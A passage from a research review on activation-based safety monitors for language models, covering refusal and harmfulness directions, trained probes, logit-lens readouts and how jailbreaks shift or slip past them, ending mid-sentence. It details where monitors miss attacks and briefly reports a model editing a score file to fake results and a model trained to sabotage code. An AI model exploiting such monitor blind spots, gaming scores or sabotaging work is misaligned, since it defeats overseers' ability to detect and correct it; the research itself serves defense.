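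This weakens the cake result, because a direction that only promotes the word "No" would also produce it. The opposite case is stronger evidence. The model normally answers "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". If that direction represented harm, adding it should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. A detector built on the harmfulness clusters in Qwen2 caught 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the refusal and harmfulness directions before the model begins its answer.

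The best position for reading refusal also varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads it at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. The term "refusal projection" therefore doesn't fully specify a readout without the layer and the token.

### More than one refusal direction

Refusal may not lie along one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a missing capability or an unclear request. But adding any of these directions increased refusal in much the same way, including refusal of harmless requests. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place.

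*Minionese* (2026) describes a more general result by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions, each of which can mediate refusal. If a model can refuse through either of two perpendicular directions, a monitor that reads only one gets zero when the model refuses through the other, so a low reading is poor evidence that the model is about to comply.

### What an angle of 73 degrees means

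Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how much the choice of token position matters in four small instruction-tuned models. One direction was computed from activations at the last prompt token, as in Arditi and colleagues' method, and the other from the maximum of each activation entry across the content tokens. Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests, but they were about 73° apart in the same layer.

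The content-token and post-instruction directions are 73° apart, which gives a cosine of about 0.29. If an activation moves 10 units along the content-token direction, its projection onto the post-instruction direction changes by only 2.9 units. A readout along either direction therefore misses most of the movement along the other. The two directions are still related, since random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.03.

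Surprisingly, each direction still separated harmful from harmless examples in the other's activations, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. This is because AUROC depends on the gap between the two groups relative to the spread within each. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages are 10 units apart along the first direction, and so 2.9 apart along the second. If each group's readings along the second direction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is about 0.98. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 0.75.

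Blatantly harmful requests are far enough from ordinary ones that the two can still be told apart after 70% of the gap is lost. A smaller movement, such as a gradual shift in the middle of an answer, may become undetectable after the same loss. Llorente-Saguer tested only single English requests with no jailbreaks, so these AUROCs come from the easy case.

The two signals are also largely separate. Removing the post-instruction direction lowered AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 for activations at the last token, but changed it by at most 0.02 for activations pooled over tokens. In models whose refusal direction had already been removed, AUROC for detecting harmful requests stayed within 0.003 of its earlier value. Llorente-Saguer leaves open whether the two directions reflect different features or the same one.

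### Refusing and not knowing

Models also decline when they can't answer reliably, which researchers call abstention. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds an abstention direction from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics or false premises. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction ranges from 0.25 to 0.68 across three models.

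The overlap between the abstention and refusal directions matters most in Gemma 3, where their cosine was highest. Moving 10 units towards abstention in that model raises the refusal projection by 6.8, so a monitor could record growing refusal when the model merely lacks information. The two directions still produced different replies: 87–96% of valid replies cited uncertainty, missing information or a false premise when the abstention direction was added, while 96–100% used safety language when the refusal direction was added.

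Lim and colleagues then subtracted the abstention direction while the models read 100 harmful prompts. The share they answered rose from near zero to between 72% and 100%, although the direction came entirely from harmless questions. To test whether its overlap with the refusal direction explained this, they removed the overlapping part and repeated the test. The effect weakened substantially in Qwen and Gemma but hardly changed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share answered was 87% compared with 88%.

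In the Llama experiment, Lim and colleagues made a change perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the projection of every prompt token at that layer stayed exactly the same. The model refused without the change and usually answered with it. The refusal projection is therefore an incomplete measurement, as is any readout that stays the same when the behavior it is meant to track changes.

However, the intervention was large, at 65% of an activation's typical length, and ordinary text may never produce such a state. A monitor at a later layer might also detect the difference. The pair is an example of what the projection can miss at that layer, and doesn't establish how often it would.

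### Across the tokens of a prompt

Recording the projection at successive tokens shows how it changes over the text. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tracked the cosine between activations and a harmfulness direction, from 20 tokens before the end of the user's instruction to 20 tokens after it, to assess whether the model treats the request as harmful. They built the direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording.

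Without a jailbreak, the cosine in Vicuna-13B rose rapidly towards the end of the instruction and then tended to fall during the answer. At the end of the instruction, it was lower with every plotted type of jailbreak than without one. Most of the other models showed a similar reduction.

Attacks that lowered the cosine more did not consistently succeed more often. The two attack types that lowered it most overall succeeded against Vicuna-13B 79% and 33% of the time. Another type lowered it less in Qwen1.5-14B but succeeded 96% of the time. The cosine fell much less in MPT-7B, even though one type succeeded against that model on 99% of requests.

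A second experiment shows how much the projection missed. Ball and colleagues computed the average shift in activations that each type of jailbreak causes, then subtracted it while the model processed attacks of other types that had previously succeeded. They repeated this after removing the harmfulness component from the shift. These are the average shares of attacks that still succeeded:

| Subtracted from the activations | Vicuna-13B | MPT-7B |
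|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak shift | 2% | 5% |
| Shift without its harmfulness component | 48% | 7% |
| Random vector | 66% | 71% |

The harmfulness component accounts for most of the shift's benefit in Vicuna, but in MPT the shift works almost as well without it. Nearly all of the benefit in MPT therefore comes from outside the projection.

The curves also average only over successful jailbreaks, so they can't show whether a low reading separates attacks that succeed from attacks that fail, which an alarm would need it to do. They don't show how far the cosine would fall if someone wrapped a harmless request in the same text.

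### Across a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives a monitor hundreds or thousands of extra readings. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) tracked a refusal score from the first token of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. The score came from a linear probe that predicted whether the model would refuse, rather than from a difference of means.

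In poorly aligned models, the score for harmful requests rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. But it dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template that closes the reasoning, and the models then complied. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Well-aligned models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

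A monitor that averages the score over the trace would miss this drop almost entirely. If the score is 0.9 for 995 tokens and 0.1 for the last five, the average is 0.896. Reading only the final template tokens avoids the problem but gives no earlier warning.

It is less clear what the high plateau measures. Yin and colleagues interpret it as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But they trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so harmfulness and refusal varied together in its training data. The plateau could therefore reflect only that the model is processing a harmful request. This is quite plausible, since Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal signals at different tokens.

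Whatever the plateau represents, the final drop in the score does seem to reflect something that affects the answer. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that push the score down at the end of the reasoning. Disabling 3% of the heads lowered the attacks' success rate to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

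*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) extracts separate refusal directions at the end of the instruction and at the end of the reasoning. A monitor for a reasoning model may also need a separate direction for each point, because a direction fitted at one may not mean the same thing at the other.

### Across a conversation

Refusal projections seem fairly stable over a short conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses alignment with the refusal direction as a gate for intervention. The gate opened for 93.0% of harmful prompts sent on their own and for 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. This test covers only two turns, and neither is designed to mislead the model.

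The best evidence from longer conversations concerns persona. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis to measure how far a model has moved from its default persona. They had three models play 275 characters, averaged the activations over their replies, and subtracted the average character's activations from the default assistant's. They then simulated 100 conversations per subject. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

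That movement is useful for safety monitoring only if it predicts harm. Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned a character and asked an unrelated question. In the second, they made one of 440 harmful requests. Position on the axis after the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, so it accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

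Among other things, the axis does not capture what kind of character the model has become. "Angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Distance from a benign reference has the same defect. In their data, harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, so a position there was a fairly good sign, but a position far from it was ambiguous.

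Holding the projection in place didn't make the models safe either. Lu and colleagues set a floor τ, near the assistant's typical value, and raised any lower projection to it:

h′ = h + max(τ − a·h, 0) a

where a is the axis, scaled to length one. Applied across several layers, this cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' performance on other tests. The remaining 40% or so occurred even though the projection at those layers was never below the floor. After the intervention, a monitor on the same axis and layers would have had nothing unusual to detect.

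Each reading also averages a whole reply, so a brief lapse within a long reply would barely change it. Lu and colleagues averaged the turn-by-turn curves across conversations as well, so the curves show the typical drift for a subject but not how early a monitor could detect drift in any one conversation.

### When the model changes

A fixed direction can also stop matching the model's refusal direction after fine-tuning. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and recomputed the refusal direction during training. It rotated away from its original position in all three models, even though the training data wasn't malicious. The rotation was fastest early on, with a marked change after one pass through the data, and it was strong in the deeper layers.

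Llorente-Saguer's results show that such a rotation can make harmful requests much harder to detect. In Gemma 3, the harmfulness direction in the instruction-tuned model lies 73° from the one in the base model (coincidentally the same angle as between the two token positions). With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the tuned model's own direction detected 75% of harmful requests, while the base model's direction detected 18%. The AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.92, so an operator who checked only the AUROC could easily have missed the problem. In the other three model families, the directions rotated by 17° to 39°, and the AUROC fell by no more than 0.01.

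## What does a trained probe's score reveal as text is read and written?

Training fits a probe's direction to its labels, so the score can be the best one-number readout of the target on examples like the training data. Training doesn't guarantee that the score will still track the target on activations that differ from those examples in ways other than the target itself.

### What training rewards

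Suppose activations for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with the same covariance. The ideal linear probe then uses the same direction as the difference between an activation's squared Mahalanobis distances to the two class means. The position along this direction is a single number, and it ranks harmful requests against harmless ones as well as any function of the full activation could.

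That holds only for the two groups in the training data. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first averages 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second stays near 0 for both. Training puts all the weight on the first number, with a threshold of about 2. If a jailbreak moves a harmful request from (4, 0) to (1, 9), the score falls below the threshold. The 9 doesn't affect the score, even though the second number was never close to 9 in training.

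The label can also stand for something the developer didn't intend. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect AI agents that secretly cooperate. The usual training data compares agents told to collude with agents that weren't, and a probe trained this way mostly detects the instruction. In the paper's alternative, every agent gets the same prompt and chooses whether to collude. The probe is then trained to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused, so the instruction can't separate the two groups.

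*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on other data. However, accuracy depends on the score threshold for classifying a request as harmful, so it could fall because all the scores shifted, even if harmful requests still ranked above harmless ones.

Both problems appear in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones with similarly alarming words. The probes ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, which other people wrote using a different method. Their AUROCs there were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that used only the words. The scores also shifted, so a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19%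 to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous.

### Jailbreaks that a final-token probe misses

Doda ran a more controlled test by keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only the text around them. Doda's probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a system that scores the activation at the prompt's last token and turns on a stronger refusal mechanism if the score is high. Working with three models, Doda trained the probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests with and without jailbreak wrappers.

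The probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests in every model. When the requests had wrappers, the probes caught 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, 86.9% in Mistral-7B and 63.6% in OLMo3-7B. Unfamiliar requests don't explain the drop, because the same probes caught at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other collections. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of harmless XSTest prompts.

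To find out what the probes missed, Doda measured how much of a given direction can affect them at all. The probe first multiplies the activation by a matrix W with 64 rows, which keeps 64 weighted sums of its entries and discards the rest. The probe-visible energy of a direction d is the share of its squared length that survives this step:

E_W(d) = ‖Π_W d‖² / ‖d‖²

Π_W d is the part of d that lies in the space spanned by W's rows. If W kept only the first entry of a two-entry activation, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would have a probe-visible energy of 0.36.

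The most important direction runs from the average harmless training prompt to the average missed jailbreak. Its energy was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The direction from harmless to plainly harmful training prompts had an energy of 9.0% to 12.6%.

Little of the missed direction is visible because training pushes W to keep whatever separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones. A wrapper adds role play, odd formatting or extra instructions, which move the last token's activation in directions this task didn't require. Doda also compared the jailbreaks that the probes caught with those they missed. Within the visible space, the difference between the two groups had a cosine of 0.68 to 0.78 with the plain harmful-harmless direction, so the probes seem to catch a jailbreak when its activation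 still resembles that of a plain harmful request.

I would be careful with the energy figures. Doda picked out the missed jailbreaks using the probe's own decisions, so they were bound to differ from harmless prompts mostly in ways that barely affect the probe. Low energy also doesn't rule out detection, since 9% to 13% was enough to catch 95% of plain requests. Detection depends on the size of the remaining gap compared with the spread within each group, as with the 73-degree angle between two refusal directions. The energy is also only an upper limit on what the score can use, because the probe then reduces those 64 sums to one number.

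A wider probe could keep more directions, but training it on the same data does not reward keeping the right ones. When Doda increased W from 64 rows to 1,024, jailbreak detection rose to 78.0% in Llama, hardly changed in Mistral, and fell to 55.7% in OLMo3.

### High scores earlier in the prompt

Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed jailbreaks. A search located the original request inside the wrapper in 279 of them across the three models, and all 279 scored above the threshold on at least one token of the request. In Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

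Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. For Llama, the highest score in a harmless prompt also averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229.

Doda describes the score on missed jailbreaks as high at first, then collapsing. In these averages, Llama's harmless prompts show the same pattern, so a high score at the request is weak evidence that the probe detected harm there. Doda trained the probes only on last tokens, so their scores at other positions may mean little.

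Doda's alternative is to model the whole sequence. The method reduces the activation at each token of the user's text to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each treats the sequence as switching between two hidden states with different typical activations. A new prompt z of T tokens gets the score

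s(z) = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_benign(z)]

which is positive when the harmful model fits better. Doda set the threshold on plain training prompts, without using any jailbreaks.

| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught by the sequence model | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Share of the probe's misses recovered | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| XSTest false positives, final-token probe | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
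| XSTest false positives, highest score over tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XSTest false positives, sequence model | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model does better on both counts, but we can't tell whether this is because it uses more tokens. It reads 64 numbers at each token, but not the same 64 that the probe keeps. In the space it uses, the missed direction has an energy of 11.5% in Llama, 29.2% in Mistral and 33.7% in OLMo3, so some of the improvement might remain even if it read only the last token. Two further tests would separate these explanations, but Doda reports neither. One would fit the same kind of model to the history of the probe's single score, and the other would give a classifier the 64 new numbers at the last token alone.

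The test sets also lack harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, so we don't know how much the sequence model responds to the harmful request and how much to the wrapper. Length may also explain some of the difference in scores between the sets, because wrapped prompts are much longer than XSTest questions. Doda found correlations of −0.03 to 0.48 between length and score within each set, but these can't show how much of that difference comes from length.

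### Scores over a reasoning trace

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) used activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful, in seven open reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One kind of probe used only the last token. The other two used all tokens, one by averaging activations and the other by taking the maximum of learned features.

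The training data varied too. Three versions used conversations from existing datasets, and the fourth used the model's own reasoning, labeled by whether the answer that followed was harmful. These are the AUROCs on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, averaged over the seven models:

| Training data | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations inside a fixed template | 70.5% | 93.1% | 92.1% |
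| Responses alone inside a template | 53.3% | 84.4% | 87.8% |
| Conversations in the usual chat format | 78.7% | 92.4% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 85.5% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

The last-token probe did worst in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its score was also unstable, moving by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Its fairest comparison is with the averaging probe, because both use the same kind of classifier, while the maximum probe uses a small neural network at each layer.

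Part of the reason the last-token probe does worse than averaging is its training data. The training template ends with "The above content is", so the probe is trained only on that ending but tested on the end of a reasoning trace. Training on the model's own reasoning shrinks the gap from 23 points to 10.

The pooling in the maximum version happens before the probe computes a score. At each layer, a network φ turns every activation into a list of features, and the probe keeps the highest value of each feature so far:

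u(t) = max over i ≤ t of φ(h(i)),  s(t) = w·u(t) + b

Suppose a probe gives two features weights of 1 and −1, and two tokens have the feature values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Scored separately, the tokens get 1 and −1, so the highest score is 1. Pooling the features before scoring gives (1, 1), which scores 0. The pooled score can therefore fall as the text continues, even though the pooled feature values never do.

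For Qwen3-8B, the probe keeps a running maximum for each of 256 features at each of 14 layers, or 3,584 in total. Each score therefore depends on thousands of numbers from earlier tokens, even though a plot of the scores shows only one number per token. This means the probe's success is little evidence that a history of scores, each computed from a single token, would work.

### What the shape of the curve adds

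Chrabąszcz and colleagues recorded the pooled score after every token and described the curve with 55 features, such as its slope, its final value and its longest run above 0.7. A second classifier used these features to predict the answer. They compared this classifier with the curve's final value alone, which they call the static probe, across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data.

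| AUROC of the static probe | Combinations | Average change with curve features | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | +21.7 points | 0 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | +6.8 points | 0 |
| 80% or above | 49 | 0.0 points | 14 |

This pattern arises partly because a probe that already scores 95% has little room to improve. But curve features helped in all 34 combinations where the static probe scored below 70%, and those are the cases where an operator facing unfamiliar text would want help.

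The second classifier also has an advantage unrelated to timing, because its training labels come from the model's own answers, while the static probe's labels come from the original dataset. On WildGuardTest, the static probe averaged 91.8% and the curve features 96.4%. A static probe trained directly on the model's own reasoning reached 96.0% in the earlier table, so better labels account for nearly all of the gain on familiar data.

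For unfamiliar data, Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested probes trained on WildGuardMix, the training counterpart of WildGuardTest, on another safety dataset called Aegis. They kept the probe fixed and trained the second classifier on curves from either dataset. The averages show how much of the improvement came from Aegis labels:

| Models | Static probe | Curve features, trained on WildGuardMix | Curve features, trained on Aegis |
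|---|---|---|---|
| Five Llama and Qwen models | 76.9% | 81.6% | 88.8% |
| Two Gemma models | 38.5% | 81.9% | 92.0% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, curve features added about 5 points without any Aegis labels, and training on Aegis, the target domain, added another 7.

For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, by contrast, the static probe had an AUROC of 30.7% on Aegis, so reversing its scores would give 69.3%. A classifier trained on Aegis could learn that reversal without using the shape of the curve. But a classifier trained on WildGuardMix, where the probe's scores already ranked examples in the right direction, had no reversal to learn and still reached 80.2% on Aegis. I think this is the study's best evidence that the curve contains information its endpoint lacks.

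Chrabąszcz and colleagues were particularly interested in unfaithful reasoning, where the written reasoning appears safe but the answer is harmful. A text-only monitor is weakest on these cases, so activations would be most useful there. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, the static probe caught 38.4% of 508 such cases and the curve features caught 42.1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and both methods missed more than half.

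Curve features from the first 5% of the reasoning predicted harmful answers with an average AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 94.4% for the whole trace. The most useful features for predicting harmful answers described where the curve settled, while those for predicting mistakes in mathematics described how much it fluctuated. The ten most useful features for each task did not overlap.

### How deployed probes combine scores

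A company that monitors live traffic needs a rule for combining scores over very long texts. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares several such rules for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Averaging dilutes the scores from a short harmful passage, just as it would hide the late drop in refusal scores that Yin and colleagues found.

Taking the maximum score across tokens avoids the dilution caused by averaging, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger at least one 59% of the time.

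Google's results show both problems. The researchers chose each threshold using short prompts, then tested the probes on long ones, with harmless examples averaging over 900,000 tokens:

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention: a weighted average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
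| Highest exponential moving average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Google selected the rule in the last row for further tests as a compromise. It requires several neighboring tokens to score highly together, and a longer prompt doesn't reduce the weight of a harmful passage. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of attacks and flagging 1.2% of harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. It also scored only prompts, so these results don't cover harm that first appears in an answer.

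Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, scores answers while the model writes them. A linear probe reads activations from all layers at each token. During training, the system averages the scores over 16 tokens, so one token that scores 16 points too high raises the average by only 1. In use, it replaces this with an exponential moving average:

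E(t) = αs(t) + (1 − α)E(t−1)

This is cheaper because the system has to remember only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may share the same harmless opening, but only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e^z, where z is its smoothed score. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so a low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange adds almost nothing to the total error, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the success rate of recorded jailbreaks, and using both reduced it most.

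When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated cases. A probe used this way can have a higher false-positive rate than would be acceptable if it blocked answers directly. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the combined system, not the probe alone. Google also found that sending uncertain cases (about 8%) to a language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

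A threshold set to allow for repeated readings can still produce more false alarms than intended on new tasks. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate over ten attempts at the same task, but the rates on new tasks were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao also calculates that it takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks to be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, so thousands of tokens from a handful of conversations aren't enough.

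Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless conversations would trigger an alarm at any point. On new conversations, 5.44% of harmless ones did, and their recurrent probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Its main advantage over simpler probes was in locating harm, since several of them were about as good at detecting whether a conversation contained any.

Alfano and colleagues divided each conversation into short passages and labeled every passage separately. The resulting probe was better at locating harm than one trained with a single label per conversation, but worse at ranking whole conversations. It also caught harmful requests more often than harmful help from the model, so an operator who wants to stop the model from giving such help should check separately how well the probe detects it.

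They also replayed successful attacks on their model that an automated attacker had found earlier. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm by the end of the answer, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behavior tested. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the replay doesn't measure how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it.

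## What do readouts taken through the model's vocabulary reveal?

A probe gets its direction from labeled examples, and it can fail on text unlike those examples. The unembedding matrix provides directions without labels, because it has a row for each token in the model's vocabulary. A monitor can apply these rows to activations from earlier layers, or combine several logits into one number.

### The logit lens and its corrections

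The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It takes three steps:

1. Record the activation h at some layer and token position.
2. Skip the remaining layers and apply the normalisation that normally comes after the last one.
3. Multiply by the unembedding matrix U and convert the logits to probabilities.

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

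In GPT-2, the top guesses in early layers were often nonsense or right only in their part of speech. In later layers they moved toward the model's final prediction, often getting close well before the last layer. For example, after "model with 175", where the correct next word was "billion", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma.

The post suggests two reasons why the lens works. Each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, and the usual training penalty on large weights favors many small changes over one big one. Intermediate activations therefore tend to use roughly the same coordinates as the final activation. But a model could rotate the activation at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then return gibberish.

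Something like this does happen. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b, while the model itself stays frozen:

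p = softmax(U · norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b until p matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Belrose and colleagues found that, with this correction, predictions improved at each successive layer and converged smoothly on the output. However, training optimizes A only to extract what helps predict the next token, so A may discard information that will matter fifty tokens later.

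In July 2026 Anthropic published a correction that does look further ahead, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces A with

J = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, ℓ)

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at token t and layer ℓ would shift the final activation at t or at a later token t′. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts keeps the effects that hold across contexts. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

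Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples from safety tests. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of a reply to an ordinary coding request. No such words appeared in the unmodified model's readout.

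These are individual cases, and a person interpreted the lists. An automatic alarm would need a list of words chosen in advance, and "manipulation" might also rank highly when a user asks about advertising. Each word's false-alarm rate would have to be measured on harmless traffic.

### What the vocabulary projection ignores

If Uv = 0 for some direction v, moving an activation along v changes no logit, so the logit lens can't detect the change. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, and the rows of U are (1, 0, 0) for "Sure" and (0, 1, 0) for "Sorry". Without normalisation, the activations (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) both give logits of 2 for "Sure" and 1 for "Sorry".

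Now suppose a later layer subtracts the third number from the first. The activations become (−1, 1, 3) and (5, 1, −3), so "Sorry" leads by 2 in the first case and "Sure" leads by 4 in the second. At the earlier layer, the lens gave identical readings for a model about to refuse and a model about to comply. A record across all the layers does separate them, but only after the subtraction. A tuned lens could separate them sooner, because A can perform the same subtraction at the earlier layer.

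Real unembedding matrices probably have few directions that are invisible in this strict sense. Llama-3.1-8B's matrix has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns, so almost any move changes some logit. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that its own word vectors may also span the whole space. The practical problem is directions that barely change the logits. If moving 10 units along v changes every logit by less than 0.01, slight noise will hide the move, as in the weakly coupled linear system. Some changes are still strictly invisible, because normalisation removes nearly all information about the activation's length, and softmax gives the same output when every logit rises equally.

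Anthropic estimates that the patterns its lens links to words make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When its researchers removed the strongest of these patterns, the model still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning nearly vanished. So a vocabulary readout best captures activity that is important at least for tasks that require deliberation.

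A margin between two word lists discards much more than the full set of logits does, because it is close to a projection onto one direction. If the logits for "Sure" and "Sorry" both rise by 3, the margin stays the same. It may also stay the same if the most likely first word changes from "The" to "Dear", even when "Dear" opens a phishing email.

Ignoring shared movement is also the main advantage of a margin. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 between the average logits of their refusal and compliance lists. In a subset of their data, the difference between the two lists predicted jailbreak success with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.594 for their average, 0.622 for the refusal list alone, and 0.518 for the compliance list alone.

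### Compliance words against refusal words

Park and colleagues' method, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks the margin S(t) between compliance and refusal words as the model writes its answer. The refusal list has 26 entries, such as "I can't", "policy" and "illegal". The compliance list has 21, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". The method splits phrases into tokens and ignores their order, so "Step 1" also puts the digit 1 on the compliance list.

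The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three kinds of attack. One is a conversation with three turns that make the topic seem normal before the harmful request. GCG appends a string of characters optimized to defeat refusal, and DeepInception wraps the request in a fictional scenario. Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack used 60 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified the answers as harmful or not.

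Two summaries of the margin predicted which of the 720 attacks would succeed. The average over the first five tokens had an AUROC of 0.771. The crossing time, the first token at which refusal words lead, had an AUROC of 0.784, though finding it can take more than five tokens. A very simple check for refusal keywords had an AUROC of 0.748, so the margin's advantage is small.

Pooling all 12 combinations also makes the margin look better than it is. DeepInception succeeded against Mistral 80% of the time and the multi-turn attack 5% of the time, so a readout that only distinguished the two attacks would still rank many of those cases correctly. Within individual combinations, the AUROC averaged 0.717 for the five-token margin and 0.679 for the crossing time. In Qwen, the five-token margin was close to chance for the GCG and multi-turn attacks, at 0.550 and 0.520.

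Park and colleagues tested whether the margin tracks the same thing as a refusal projection by building a difference-of-means direction at the middle layer of each model. Because a high margin means compliance and a high projection means refusal, the two should be negatively correlated. Over the first five readings, the correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations and positive for Qwen under the multi-turn attack (+0.33) and under DeepInception (+0.17).

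"Agreement" here means only that the correlation has the expected sign. The correlations in Llama were strong (−0.70 to −0.79), but Mistral's under DeepInception was −0.14, or about 2% of shared variation. The direction also came from harmful and harmless prompts, so it may partly measure harmfulness.

The same experiment allows a rare direct comparison of two readouts on one target. Averaged over the four models, these are their AUROCs for predicting whether an attack succeeds:

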